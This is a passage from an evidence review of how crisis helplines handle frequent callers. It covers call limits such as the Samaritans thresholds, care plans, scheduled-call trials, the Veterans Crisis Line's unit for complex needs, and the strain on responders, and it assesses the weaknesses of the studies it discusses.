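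Statistical adjustment helps only with measured differences. Crisis Text Line's survey, for example, recorded depression and anxiety symptoms but not how many years they had lasted. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem either, because they call more as they get worse and less as they improve. Calls and distress would therefore rise together whichever caused the other.

A randomised trial could separate them. A crisis line could randomly assign its frequent callers to two kinds of help, such as the usual response and longer-term support, rather than refuse calls from half of them, which would be unethical. Researchers would then interview everyone at fixed intervals, including those who had stopped calling, since call records capture people only when they choose to call. Mishara and colleagues add that some benefits might appear only after long periods of contact,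 and that different kinds of frequent caller need separate study. They found no such trial. A programme of 12 support calls reported some improvement but had no comparison group.

A trial would struggle to recruit enough frequent callers. Only 185 people called the US line at least 30 times in October 2020. If a trial enrolled all of them, and 41% of those given the usual response had suicidal thoughts again, as in Gould's interviews, then by a rough calculation it could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 percentage points, which is more than most services could hope for. Researchers would need to combine several countries' lines, lower the 30-call threshold or measure each person many times. Large AI companies have far more users and, with proper consent and safeguards, could compare two ways of responding much more easily. Their results would apply to AI companions but might not apply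 to crisis lines.

### Is staying alive and stable a success?

Mishara and Côté expect longer support to help some frequent callers improve over time, but not most. Many have illnesses, disabilities or painful histories that talking won't remove, and calling is one of their main ways of coping. Unchanged distress after a year is a good result for someone who would otherwise have got worse.

A call that helps someone through one night may save their life, even if they call again the next evening, still depressed. In the American Psychiatric Association's *New Report Calls for Research on 988 Crisis Line Effectiveness*, Adam Bryant Miller and colleagues describe suicidal crises as often intense but short-lived.

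Almost any service would meet this standard, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Mishara and Daigle knew of only three suicide attempts after the 617 calls in their study, although they could not trace everyone. Nearly all frequent callers will be alive next year whether or not the calls help, and some will be stable but miserable. A line could also keep someone stable while replacing help that would have done more, and the call records would not show this.

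Survival and stability are reasonable goals for someone with a lasting condition, but they show that a service helps only if similar people fared worse without it. In a trial of realistic size, researchers would learn more from measuring how long suicidal episodes last, how often people need emergency care, and whether they manage to sleep, work or see friends. They could also ask frequent callers what they want from the calls, since someone who hopes to get through the evening and someone who hopes to stop needing the line would judge the same results differently.

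## What happens when a crisis line limits calls?

Call limits restrict how often, how long or when a person can contact a crisis line. They reduce the time the line spends on frequent callers, but nobody knows whether they help or harm those callers, because researchers have mostly counted calls.

### Kinds of limit

A service can cap how many calls someone makes or how long each one lasts, take that person's calls only at certain hours, or block their number for a while. In the 1990s, a Samaritans branch in southern Alberta, Canada, allowed its repeat callers two calls a day of up to 15 minutes each, and none between midnight and 8 a.m. Samaritans Inc., an Australian line, reserves the right in its *Fair Use* policy to limit both the number and the length of calls from people who ring repeatedly, but gives no figures. A service can also make some callers wait in a separate queue, as the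 US Veterans Crisis Line has done.

Each kind of limit affects different callers. The 40 heaviest callers to Samaritans Ireland each made about eight three-minute calls a day, so a 15-minute cap would hardly have affected them, while a limit of two calls a day would have stopped about three-quarters of their calls. A cap on length mostly affects people who call less often but talk for longer. An overnight ban takes the line away when a person's doctor, and probably their friends, are unavailable too.

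### The Samaritans rule

Samaritans, which runs a national listening line in the UK, currently restricts any phone number that makes 100 calls or more, or spends 20 hours or more talking to volunteers, within a rolling 30-day period. The process then has four steps:

1. The caller hears a recorded message saying that Samaritans would like to talk about how they use the service.
2. The caller leaves a voicemail for the Caller Support Team with a name, a number and whether the team may leave a message.
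3. A Caller Support Officer rings back to discuss how the person uses the line, why they might need it more and where else they could get help. The two may agree a support plan that lets the person keep talking to volunteers.
4. If the person does not get in touch, the officer cannot reach them, or the team still wants the restriction after the conversation, it stays in place for 30 days.

These thresholds allow a lot of contact. Twenty hours in 30 days is 40 minutes a day, so someone who talks for 45 minutes every evening would reach the limit in just under four weeks, and someone who makes three 10-minute calls a day would never reach it. The 100-call threshold is five times the monthly rate researchers used to define frequent callers at Lifeline, so many callers who meet that definition would never hear the message.

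The restriction applies to a phone number rather than a person, so presumably someone with a second phone can keep calling, while everyone who shares a hostel phone may lose access because of one resident. To get the restriction lifted early, callers have to give a name and number to a service they may have chosen because it was anonymous.

Samaritans has a different rule for threats, sexually abusive or manipulative calls, and targeted personal abuse. If volunteers repeatedly report such calls, Samaritans blocks the number for 90 days, and further reports lead to a 12-month ban. The rule depends on what a person says, so it should never apply to someone who has only called often.

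### What the studies measured

*Systematic review of research into frequent callers to crisis helplines*, by Middleton, Gunn and colleagues (2014), found only three studies that had tested a way of managing frequent callers, and only two of the three involved a limit. The later review by Mishara and colleagues lists no newer test of limits.

| Study | What the service did | Callers | Result | Comparison group |
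|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barmann (1980) | Limited calling time, assigned each person a counsellor and rang them once a week | 14, of whom 7 got the programme | Mean calls fell from 24 to 11 | Fell from 24 to 21 |
| Brunet and colleagues (1994) | Offered letters from an assigned counsellor, with no limit on calls | 22, of whom 5 finished | Mean talk time over three months fell from 541 to 261 minutes | None |
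| Hall and Schlosar (1995) | Allowed two 15-minute calls a day and none overnight | Not given in either review | Total talk time fell from 172.2 to 82.3 hours | None |

The Alberta branch's policy is the purest test of a limit. In *Repeat Callers and the Samaritan Telephone Crisis Line*, Hall and Schlosar compared the time volunteers spent on repeat callers before the policy and five months after it began. It fell from 172.2 hours to 82.3, a drop of 52%. Their abstract reports a 48% drop, but 48% is the share of the time that remained. The size of the study is also uncertain. The 2014 review gives 1,351 calls and the later review gives 13,510, so one figure presumably has an extra or missing zero.

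We can learn little from a fall in talk time, because a service that refuses calls beyond a cap will almost inevitably spend less time on the people it refuses. It is also harder to credit the cap with the whole drop because the five women who completed the letter-writing programme could call as much as they liked, yet their talk time also fell by 52%. They may have been unusual, since 17 others did not persist with the letters. But heavy callers often call less after a while anyway, and neither study had a comparison group to show how much of the fall would have happened without a change in policy.

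Barmann's study, *Therapeutic Management of Chronic Callers to a Suicide Prevention Center*, had a randomly chosen comparison group. Barmann reports that the programme lasted seven weeks and that the difference between the groups persisted at a nine-week follow-up. The summary describes a one-hour limit on each call, whereas the 2014 review describes a weekly limit on calling time. Either way, callers in crisis could still ring at any time, though staff reminded them of the restrictions. The result is promising for a group of seven, but besides the limit, callers had a personal counsellor and a weekly call from the centre. Any of the three measures could have reduced the number of calls, and the weekly call may have replaced some of them.

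Only the Alberta study reported on callers' safety. According to Middleton, it found a minor reduction in suicidal behaviour, which Pirkis and colleagues took as a sign that limits show some promise. The 2014 review does not explain how the branch measured the change. If volunteers noted suicidal behaviour during calls, shorter and fewer calls would have given them fewer chances to note it, and they would have learned nothing about callers who had stopped ringing.

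The possible harms are just as poorly understood. Middleton pointed out in 2017 that nobody had investigated whether limits trigger further crises. A fixed threshold like the one at Samaritans would make a good study possible. Someone who talked to volunteers for 19 hours in the past 30 days probably resembles someone who talked for 21, but only the second person faces a restriction. Comparing the two groups' later suicide attempts and emergency visits would come close to a randomised trial, without researchers refusing anyone a call. The study would need enough callers near the threshold, as well as callers' consent and identities, which an anonymous line does not normally have.

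### Access and scope

The most common argument for limits is that they let other people get through. Lifeline (2015) warned that answering one person's frequent calls may prevent several others from connecting. One-off callers to Samaritans Ireland talked for an average of 36 minutes, so someone who talks for 20 hours in total uses as much time as about 33 of them. Samaritans Inc. gives priority to people at imminent risk and says it limits calls to keep the line open for them.

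This argument is strong only when all the responders are busy, since a call at a quiet hour keeps nobody waiting. A monthly cap counts calls at busy and quiet times equally. One of the ten recommendations that Mishara and colleagues collected was to keep taking frequent callers' calls whenever staff are available. A limit that applied only at busy times would improve access more than a monthly cap and take less away from the people it restricts, though I know of no crisis line that has tested one.

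The argument also assumes that the person who gets through needs the line more than the person who does not, which will often be untrue. In 1970, Lester and Brockopp's *Chronic callers to a suicide prevention center* found that frequent callers were as likely to be suicidal as the average caller. The study covered only 24 frequent callers, some of whom called little more than once a month, but later, larger studies give no reason to think that heavy callers are at lower risk. To reach the people in most danger, a line would do better to ask each caller about suicide than to go by the number of previous calls. AI companions have no queue, so access matters less and limits on their use would need a different justification.

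A second argument for limits is that crisis lines exist for short, acute crises, so a person who needs years of support should get it elsewhere, and a limit may push them to look. This works only if they can find help that meets their needs. Mishara and colleagues object that many frequent callers already have other care that falls short, and for them a limit removes one source of support without adding another.

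### Does answering reinforce calling?

The third argument is that unlimited calls are bad for the callers themselves. Samaritans staff made this case to a restricted caller, writing that as people become more reliant on the line, "the more we see their contacts increasing". Psychologists call a consequence reinforcing if it makes the behaviour that led to it more likely to happen again. Applied to crisis lines, the reasoning goes like this:

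1. A person feels distressed and calls.
2. Someone kind answers, and the person feels better.
3. The next time they feel distressed, they are more likely to call and less likely to try anything else.
4. They get less practice at coping in other ways, so they need to call more often.

The first two steps and the first half of the third describe any service that works, such as a good dentist whose patients return. Calling does harm if it replaces other ways of coping, so to establish harm, researchers would need to show that frequent callers lose those other ways because they call. No study of crisis lines has shown this.

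If responders give more time and warmth to callers who mention suicide, callers may also learn, without intending to, that they get more help when things get worse. Dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who are repeatedly suicidal or harm themselves, has a rule meant to prevent this. The psychologist Marsha Linehan, who founded the therapy, had been a psychiatric inpatient. According to *First do no harm*, a study of the therapy's negative effects, she came to believe that hospital staff had reinforced her suicidal behaviour by trying to help.

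Patients in dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) can phone their therapist between sessions for brief support in using the skills they have learned (Chapman, 2025, *Optimizing DBT Phone Coaching (Part 1)*). Under the 24-hour rule, a patient who attempts suicide or self-harms cannot have this contact for the next 24 hours (Psychotherapy Academy, *The 24-hour rule in DBT*). The therapist wants the patient to call beforehand, while coaching can still help them cope another way. Afterwards, the skills can no longer replace the self-harm, and a sympathetic conversation might reinforce it. The rule does not apply to adolescents.

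Good evidence supports the therapy as a whole. Mad in America's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy Reduces Self-Harm and Suicide Attempts* reports a meta-analysis of 18 controlled trials, which found that the therapy reduced self-harm, suicide attempts and the use of psychiatric crisis services. But patients in such trials receive several things at once, typically individual therapy, skills classes and telephone coaching. Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk* that little was known about which of these components people need.

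There is even less evidence on the telephone coaching. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology*, a review of remote forms of the therapy, found no randomised trials or before-and-after studies of what the calls add. It did find a study by Chalker and colleagues in which patients who had more contact between sessions were more likely to stay in treatment, and their psychosocial problems decreased more. Overstepping the therapist's limits on calls was unrelated to how patients fared. More committed patients may both call more and improve more, so the study doesn't prove that calls help, but it doesn't suggest that frequent contact does harm either. None of this work tests the 24-hour rule separately, so the rule rests mainly on behavioural theory and clinical experience.

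Even if the rule works, it offers little support for capping calls to a crisis line. It lasts a day rather than a month, and it applies to someone who already has a therapist and regular sessions. It is triggered by self-harm, not by the number of calls. The therapy also encourages people to call early. Under a monthly cap, the Lifeline caller whose responder had told her to ring at the first warning signs would use up her allowance by following that advice. Behavioural theory better supports regular calls that do not depend on how bad someone feels, such as Barmann's weekly call, because the person then gets attention without having to be in crisis.

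Call records also fit the reinforcement argument poorly. If answering calls steadily increased calling, most heavy callers should stay heavy callers, but most of Lifeline's did not. Reinforcement may still explain the few who call every day for years. But according to behavioural theory, people often try harder to get a reliable reward when it suddenly stops, before they give up, which could be dangerous if the caller is suicidal.

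### Abandonment and openness

Critics have long argued that limiting calls abandons people who need help. LifeLine International's 2026 guide says that punitive denial of service and "discretionary limits on access" are neither effective nor appropriate, and could be harmful. The passage cites a review by Mishara and colleagues, who concluded that there was too little evidence to support the advantages or disadvantages of any approach. The warning about harm is a reasonable precaution, but research has not shown that limits are ineffective, and the few available results suggest that they reduce calls.

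The guide does not advise unlimited calls either. It warns that unmanaged frequent calling may harm the caller, and tells services to explain the boundaries of their support and talk honestly with people about their calling patterns. The Samaritans rule follows some of this advice. Its thresholds are fixed, so individual volunteers do not decide whom to restrict, and callers can discuss a plan. But the restriction comes before the conversation, and a caller who cannot face the conversation stays restricted.

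*The Samaritans*, Hunt's article for the British newspaper Morning Star, describes how a call limit felt to Helen Timson, a disability campaigner with complex post-traumatic stress disorder. Timson was grieving for her mother and felt increasingly unsafe. When she rang, she heard a recorded message that her number had spent too long in contact with volunteers and that the support team worked from 9 to 5 on weekdays. Anyone who heard it on a Friday evening would have to wait until Monday to speak to the team. When Timson got through, the team offered her calls at agreed times, which she declined because her needs were unpredictable. She said it felt like being "put on the naughty step" and that she would never call again.

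This is one person's account, and others may have welcomed a plan. But a study that measured only talk time would record Timson's departure as an improvement.

Hunt also complained that callers could not know about the limits until they reached them, because the only mention on the charity's website was a paragraph under "abusive and threatening behaviour". Samaritans now publishes both thresholds, the steps that follow and the length of the restriction, but it does so in the complaints section. The information there is written for people who have already lost access and mentions no warning for those approaching the limit. The support team told Timson that speaking to people "at the earliest opportunity" may reduce the risk of dependency. If so, it would be better to speak to them before the block, perhaps at 15 hours, while they can still reach a volunteer that night.

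## Do care plans, assigned workers and scheduled calls help?

Care plans, assigned workers and scheduled calls are meant to give frequent callers help that better suits a lasting problem, whereas call limits only restrict their access. Callers have mostly liked scheduled calls, and some rang less often afterwards, but almost no controlled evidence shows that any of these measures improves frequent callers' lives. In the one small trial, Barmann's, seven people got an assigned counsellor and a weekly call, but the centre limited their calls at the same time.

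### What a care plan contains

A care plan shows every responder how to help a particular caller, whereas a safety plan is for the caller to use in a suicidal crisis. The 988 Lifeline suggests that centres circulate a short description of the person so that responders respond consistently. The plan can also include coping steps the person has agreed to try, and any limits on the length, frequency or subject of their calls. LifeLine International suggests recording which support techniques are useful, generally with the person's consent. If breathing exercises never help someone, a note could save them from explaining this to each new responder.

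Services differ in who writes the plan. At a 988 centre, a supervisor may ring the person, or take their next call, to ask what has and hasn't helped and work out a plan with them. According to GAO, a review team of former responders at the Veterans Crisis Line studies the person's earlier calls and decides how colleagues should handle the next ones. Interviews in *Exploring a model of care for frequent callers to counselling helplines* (2021) describe a similar process elsewhere, in which staff review the case and then write a coordination plan.

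The veterans' line attaches each plan to a phone number, and its phone system alerts whoever answers. Centres in the 988 network may keep plans in a database, and responders sometimes recognise people by name, voice or internet address. All these methods can fail when someone borrows a phone or withholds their number. An AI companion that remembers earlier conversations might find the plan more reliably, though this is an inference.

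Plans also go out of date. The veterans' line requires a review every 90 days, while the 988 Lifeline asks for regular reviews without setting an interval. A responder who reads in an old plan that someone usually calls about loneliness may not think to ask about suicide. The Lifeline therefore tells responders to ask on every contact, even if the person has never mentioned suicidal thoughts.

### A plan to help or a plan to reduce calls?

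Mishara and Côté recommend a care plan based on each person's needs and resources, "not a management plan", which aims to reduce calls. A care plan succeeds if the person is better off, even if they call as often as before.

The same instruction can help a caller or merely reduce calls. The 988 Lifeline suggests that someone who is not suicidal could agree to spend 30 minutes on coping steps, or contact another supporter, before calling again. This can teach the person a skill and reduce calls, but if the steps don't work, the plan only stops the person from calling for 30 minutes. The Lifeline asks centres to design limits that benefit the caller as well as the centre, but it also tells them to seek advice if the limits don't reduce calls to a manageable level. A centre would have to ask callers how they were doing, as well as count their calls, to find out whether a plan was helping them.

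### Ten recommendations

Mishara and colleagues collected ten recommendations from the research on frequent callers, with arguments for and against each.

| Recommendation | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage callers to stop, or severely limit their use | Frees capacity and eases the strain on responders | May abandon people whose other services fall short |
| Limit the number and length of calls, but keep assessing suicide risk | Frees capacity and may help callers control their calling | Same as above |
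| Assign one responder to each caller | Consistent help that suits the person | May foster dependence, and the caller loses other responders' approaches |
| Write an individual plan for all responders to follow | Consistent help that suits the person | Takes staff time to write and update |
| Ring callers regularly instead of waiting for them to call | Relieves the line and improves continuity | Help may be missing when the person needs it most |
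| Involve family and friends | They are always available | Some callers have nobody willing to help |
| Offer brief, structured help for anxiety and depression | May reduce symptoms | Resembles psychotherapy, which is outside a crisis line's role |
| Keep taking calls whenever staff are free | Needs no extra resources | Does nothing about responders' negative feelings |
| Give responders regular supervision | Supports responders and may improve their help | May not reduce calls, and may seem unfair to other callers |
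| Use paid staff instead of volunteers | Better continuity, and protects volunteers | Costs more, with no evidence that callers benefit |

These are mostly arguments from clinical experience, and several of the measures require callers to give up their anonymity.

Experts disagree most directly about assigned responders. The 988 Lifeline advises centres not to transfer people to a worker they ask for, because this may reinforce frequent contact and disrupt the centre's work. Mishara and Côté, who studied calls to the same line, recommend letting people keep their favourite responders where feasible, but no trial supports either approach.

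Frequent callers whom Middleton interviewed liked being able to reach someone else after a bad call, while those in a later Lifeline trial valued hearing from the same responder each time. A service could offer both by having a familiar responder make the planned calls and whoever is free take the rest.

### The Melbourne model

The University of Melbourne team proposed something close to this after its research on Lifeline's callers. In the model that Pirkis and colleagues designed, a frequent caller would go through these steps:

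1. The telephone system flags the person's number, or a responder recognises them, and Lifeline offers them the new service. They are free to decline.
2. If they accept, they speak to a specially trained responder, who becomes their regular contact. They give their name and contact details, and the responder gives a name too, though it may be a pseudonym.
3. The two agree on goals, on the timing and length of calls, and on what to do in an emergency.
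4. Each call is a session that follows on from the last. The responder asks about earlier problems and any homework, and may use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people to identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.
5. The calls may become less frequent over time, for example from daily to weekly and eventually monthly.

Someone in an acute crisis could still ring the ordinary line between appointments. With some callers, the responder and the family doctor would write a shared care plan. Because most frequent callers already see a doctor, the aim is to improve links between services and reduce the number of doctors a person relies on, rather than add another referral.

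The model addresses the worry about dependence by limiting how long the service lasts and letting callers switch to another responder. However, it also makes a care plan hard to separate from a management plan, because Pirkis and colleagues wanted the sessions to replace a person's regular use of the helpline and worried about "rewarding" frequent callers with a special service.

Appointments are also unlikely to suit everyone. They seem better suited to people who call every day as part of a routine than to those who call in response to upsetting events, which are unpredictable. Helen Timson, the campaigner whose calls Samaritans restricted, turned down agreed times for that reason.

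Pirkis and colleagues recommended a pilot and then a randomised trial against usual care. They wanted the trial to count each person's calls to both the new service and the existing one, because people might use the new service in addition to the old. No such trial appears to have followed, and in 2026 LifeLine International still described the model as "proposed". *Literature Review on Frequent Callers* (Zeng, 2025), written for the operator of Lifeline New Zealand, describes the model's features but no test of it. Even a successful trial would not show which part of the model had worked, because it combines several of the ten recommendations.

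### Trials of scheduled calls

Lifeline Australia tried several similar measures from April to November 2024. It paid nine experienced responders to take calls only from frequent callers. The responders tried new ways of talking, referrals to online self-help, scheduled calls and short-term counselling focused on solutions. The counselling did not suit most frequent callers.

Most callers were not assigned to one of the nine, who answered 5,413 calls, only 3% of those made by the 874 people in the project. After speaking to one of the nine, people were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes than after speaking to another responder. This suggests their calls went better, but unless the telephone system assigned calls at random, the difference could also be due to when the nine worked or how long they talked.

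A responder made the scheduled calls to each participant twice a week for four weeks, to talk outside moments of crisis and prepare a "wellness plan" for future crises. On average, participants' own calls to Lifeline fell from 65 in the 30 days before the trial to 30 in a 30-day period at follow-up, and their total talk time fell from 22 hours to 11.

This is a large fall, but the trial had no comparison group, and responders chose whom to invite. Before the trial, the participants had also been calling more than twice as often as the average person in the wider project, who made about 26 calls a month by a rough calculation from Lifeline's figures. Some of them would probably have called less the next month anyway, through regression to the mean.

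The participants' accounts are more encouraging. *Lifeline Calls You*, Lifeline Australia's summary of their feedback, reports that 16 people completed the trial, meaning they took at least five of the eight calls. Most felt cared for, and they particularly valued predictable calls from the same responder. One had gone from calling every day to calling about once a week, and sometimes realised, when about to call, that there was no need. Participants felt they could still ring whenever they needed to, so the drop in this person's calls seems to reflect less need rather than less access.

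The trial helped most when people had already begun to think about changing something in their lives. Two participants felt they had to stay in the trial, although they didn't want to. People therefore need an easy way to leave later as well as the freedom to decline at the start, especially when the person helping them has been kind.

Lifeline Australia began offering a similar small programme in November 2025. Its page for people interested in joining, *Lifeline calls you*, describes two calls a week for four weeks, each up to 45 minutes long. The calls take place during the day on weekdays, so people whose worst hours are at night will still depend on the ordinary line.

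An earlier Australian programme, the Wellbeing Support Program, lasted longer, with trained helpers making 12 calls to each participant. Mishara and colleagues report that 20 interviews and a study of written records showed that callers were satisfied and that there was some improvement. But only 45% remained by the end, and there was no comparison group. If the people who left were the ones it had not helped, the interviews may give too favourable a picture. The letter-writing programme of the 1990s lost an even larger share. A service that starts a long programme should expect many people to drop out, and should make it easy for them to return to the ordinary line.

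### The Veterans Crisis Line's unit for complex needs

The Veterans Crisis Line has used individual plans on a much larger scale, in its unit for frequent and abusive callers. When a responder reports a caller, the review team decides whether to class the person as a "customer with complex needs" and which measures to apply. GAO describes three:

- **A protocol:** individual guidance for whoever answers the call. The team reviews it every 90 days.
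- **Special routing:** the person's calls go directly to responders with extra training. The team reviews this every 90 days too.
- **A queue:** the person waits for 10 or 30 minutes before their call goes to the unit. The team reviews this every week.

People in the queue hear a recorded "caring message" about why they are waiting, how to change their behaviour so that they can leave the queue, and what to do in a crisis. The average wait for answered calls across the whole line was 9.3 seconds, but GAO excluded time in this queue from its waiting-time figures on the advice of the line's officials.

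Between October 2022 and May 2024, the team met the deadline for 89% of queue and routing reviews and 81% of protocol reviews, and it completed nearly all the rest no more than two days late. If each database entry represents one scheduled review, about 800 callers had a protocol at any given time, 250 had special routing and 50 were in the queue.

Podlogar, Carolina and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Complex Needs of Customers Who Contact the Veterans Crisis Line*, studied 1,096 people whom the line had placed in the category by the end of 2020. At its largest in 2020, the group accounted for 0.4% of phone numbers and 22% of calls. After the programme began, these frequent callers made significantly fewer calls per year on average, while the number of calls from other callers did not change.

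The others are a poor comparison group because they had never called often, so their numbers had little room to fall. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A 30-minute wait also discourages people from calling whether or not they feel better, and the reported results cover calls, not the veterans' health.

LifeLine International advises against combining the two groups. A service can reasonably ask someone who threatens staff to change their behaviour. But if a person has only called often, the behaviour in question is asking for help, and a long wait in the queue could be dangerous if they are suicidal. 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* provides separate guidance for abuse. It lets a centre divert even abusive callers to a recorded message only after the centre has assessed them as not at risk and tried other measures.

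A recent change at the veterans' line could help to show whether a written plan is enough without a specially trained responder. Since March 2024, when nobody in the unit is free, the system has immediately sent the unit's calls to the main line, where 84% of responders have not taken the unit's 32-hour training. Main-line responders took more than 6,000 of these calls by the end of September. Officials assumed that any responder could manage them by following the protocols, but GAO found that the line had not compared the quality of these calls with those the unit handled. The line already monitors calls for quality, so it could probably make this comparison with little extra work.

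### Evidence from other patients

Studies of other people at risk give some indirect evidence about planned contact. *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* analyses AlgoS, a randomised trial of follow-up after a suicide attempt. One group received usual care. In the other group, people who had made their first attempt also got a card with a number they could ring at any hour. Psychologists telephoned people who had made earlier attempts 10 to 21 days after the latest one. If they couldn't reach someone after three tries, the team sent postcards over the following months.

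The trial was inconclusive, according to the paper's subtitle, so it doesn't show whether adding a little contact helps. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to frequent callers, who already have a great deal of contact. Scheduled calls would have to help them in some other way, perhaps by being predictable or by coming from a familiar person.

*Multicomponent Intervention for Patients Admitted to an Emergency Unit for Suicide Attempt* describes a package closer to the Melbourne model. Each patient had the same case manager throughout. The two wrote a crisis plan, met relatives and existing carers early on, and kept in touch by telephone for three months. The study was exploratory, so it is better suited to showing whether hospital staff can deliver such a package than whether the package works. Its patients had also just attempted suicide, whereas many frequent callers have been ringing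 for years about problems that change little.

Emergency departments also write care plans for patients who come often. Some of these patients are probably frequent callers too, since people in the Melbourne team's cohort who used helplines more also made more emergency visits. Hospital trials can test whether a shared plan helps when a different member of staff sees the patient each time, as happens on most crisis lines. But hospitals know who their patients are and can examine and treat them. A trial that measured only the number of visits would have the same weakness as the studies that counted calls.

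Safety planning has better evidence, but mostly from people who already had a relationship with a clinician. A full safety plan lists warning signs, ways of coping alone, people and places that offer distraction, people who can help, emergency services, and steps to make the home safer. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, found little evidence from crisis lines, so they surveyed 97 staff at the state's six 988 centres and interviewed 28 of them. Staff gave safety planning average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for being appropriate, feasible and acceptable. Those with graduate degrees rated it somewhat lower, perhaps because they knew more about what longer treatment can offer. These scores reflect staff opinion and don't show whether safety planning prevents suicide attempts.

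The interviews suggest why safety planning may work less well for frequent callers. One responder said that regular callers usually had a plan already and were not ringing for another. Others described people who had nobody to list as a contact. If someone lives alone and their own ways of coping have failed, ringing the crisis line may be the only step in their plan that still works, so they would be following the plan correctly every time they called.

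## What does answering repeated distress do to staff and volunteers?

Crisis lines limit calls and write care plans partly to protect the people who answer. Responders often find frequent callers frustrating and tiring. But researchers have not shown that these calls cause burnout, because most studies measured the strain of crisis work as a whole or grouped frequent callers with abusive ones.

### What responders say about frequent callers

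Responders have reported frustration, resentment and burnout from dealing with frequent callers, as well as feeling manipulated and not competent to help, according to Mishara and colleagues. For burnout, they cite Kinzel and Nanson's *Education and Debriefing* (2000), an article about how to stop volunteers from burning out and leaving. Kinzel and Nanson name repeat callers, the nature of crisis calls and volunteers' own ways of coping as causes of compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring for people in distress. Their summary gives no figures for these causes, so we cannot tell how much frequent callers add.

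Willems, Drossaert and colleagues (2021), in *Mental wellbeing in crisis line volunteers*, held focus groups with 22 volunteers at the Listen Line, a Dutch service, and interviewed eight former volunteers. Volunteers associated frequent callers with irritation and fatigue, often because nothing seemed to change. One found it hard when a familiar caller told the same story as last time and had made no progress. Another described people who rang four times in an hour and said exactly the same thing.

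Only the former volunteers said they had felt bored by having the same kind of conversation over and over, or had found the work meaningless when a caller did not benefit or seemed to ring the line instead of seeking treatment. Eight people are too few to explain why volunteers leave, but studies that cover only current responders may understate the strain.

Staff at 988 centres in Missouri described similar frustrations to Shields and colleagues. One responder said of a woman who rang regularly, "when we see her name coming up, we kind of just all groan". The woman usually told them that therapy and breathing exercises did not help her. Shields and colleagues mostly blame gaps in community services and staff training, but they also suspect some bias against callers like her. Such reactions might help explain why responders expressed no empathy in nearly half of the calls Mishara and Côté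 assessed, although they studied what responders did rather than how they felt.

### Abuse, suicide and the rest of the job

When researchers ask responders which calls affect them badly, responders name several other kinds of calls more often than those from frequent callers. *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* (2024), by Kitchingman's team, reports interviews in which eighteen Lifeline responders answered this question. Eleven named calls about suicide, ten named unwelcome calls, including sexual ones, seven named calls about something they had been through themselves, and three named callers whose problems had lasted for many years.

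Five participants named "angry/abusive/frequent callers", which the paper treats as a single category. It is therefore unclear how many of the five, if any, meant people who only called often. LifeLine International wants frequent callers distinguished from angry or abusive ones, yet it cites this study in its own passage on the strain of frequent calls.

A larger survey also points to abuse, among other things. Sercombe, Devine and colleagues (2024), in *Holding the Line*, asked 422 responders from 38 Australian services to choose from a list everything that had harmed their wellbeing. The most common answers were:

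- callers who expected more than the role could provide (44%);
- argumentative callers (41%);
- callers with sexual intentions (40%);
- conversations that ended in uncertainty (40%).

One in ten said nothing about the role had harmed them. One in five had high compassion fatigue, but a third got a great deal of satisfaction from helping. About 30% had high or very high psychological distress, compared with 10% of the general population. The job may not be the cause of this distress, because 40% had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves, and people with that experience may be drawn to the work.

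Earlier studies are hard to combine. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, in which rates of poor wellbeing ranged from 3% to 77%. The extremes measure different things, since 3% is the share of volunteers with some suicidal thoughts in one study and 77% is the share with symptoms of compassion fatigue in another. The review's list of stressful features of the work includes urgent calls, abusive or manipulative calls, and never finding out what happened to a caller. In one study, volunteers regularly cited abusive and manipulative calls as a reason people left. Another review, *Telephone Crisis Support Workers' Psychological Distress and Impairment*, found the data too few and too weak for firm conclusions.

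The best measurements come from the survey half of the Lifeline project. Kitchingman, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, questioned 110 responders just before a shift, just after it and a week later. During the shift, they took an average of seven calls and talked for just under two hours. They finished more tired and less energetic, but also less tense. Their overall mood score rose from 1.9 to 4.2, on a scale from −20 to 100 where higher is worse, and fell to 2.8 a week later. Everyone who answered the burnout questions scored low.

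In Lifeline's earlier call records, frequent callers made 60% of the calls. If that still held, they made about four of the seven calls in a typical shift. Responders can apparently take many such calls without burning out, at least when they work no more than one shift a week, as everyone in this sample did. But people who had already burnt out had presumably left, and the burnout questions were not very reliable in this group. Responders recorded the length and subject of each call but, judging by the paper's list of measures, not whether the person had called before, so the data can't be used to compare calls from frequent callers with other calls.

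### The Veterans Crisis Line

Burnout looks far more common among the paid staff of the Veterans Crisis Line. GAO surveyed 946 responders in May 2024, and 484 (51%) replied. Of those who replied, 52% felt burnt out, although 64% were satisfied with their job. Because nearly half did not reply, the true share who felt burnt out could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. Staff turnover was 17% in 2024, which officials said did not concern them.

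The survey allows a rough comparison because 77 of the respondents also worked in the unit for frequent and abusive callers. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, except the second row, which shows the share who disagreed that they had enough time.

| Statement | Main line (479) | Special unit (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Feel burnt out | 52% | 48% |
| Not enough time to reset between calls | 52% | 32% |
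| Daily workload is manageable | 55% | 68% |
| Workload can make it hard to be fully present for callers | 31% | 31% |

The unit's staff were no worse off, which suggests that difficult callers are not the main cause of burnout. Extra training and recovery time may have protected them, and three-quarters said the unit's training had given them the skills they needed. Another possibility is that resilient people choose the unit, or that those who struggle there leave. The 77 also answer the main line, so they are counted in both groups, which blurs the comparison. The unit takes abusive callers too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of frequent callers.

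GAO was more worried about the main line, where 84% of responders lack the unit's training. From March to September 2024, they received at least 6,000 rerouted calls, a monthly rate at least two and a half times the earlier one. GAO warned that this could add to burnout and turnover, and officials accepted that responders without the training may struggle with these calls and need longer to recover from them.

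The 6,000 rerouted calls over seven months averaged less than one a month for each of the 946 responders. They are unlikely to explain why half the respondents felt burnt out, even if some calls were very upsetting and some shifts received more of them than others. Lack of recovery time affected many more people. It was worst on the chat service, where nearly half of responders often or always handled two conversations at once.

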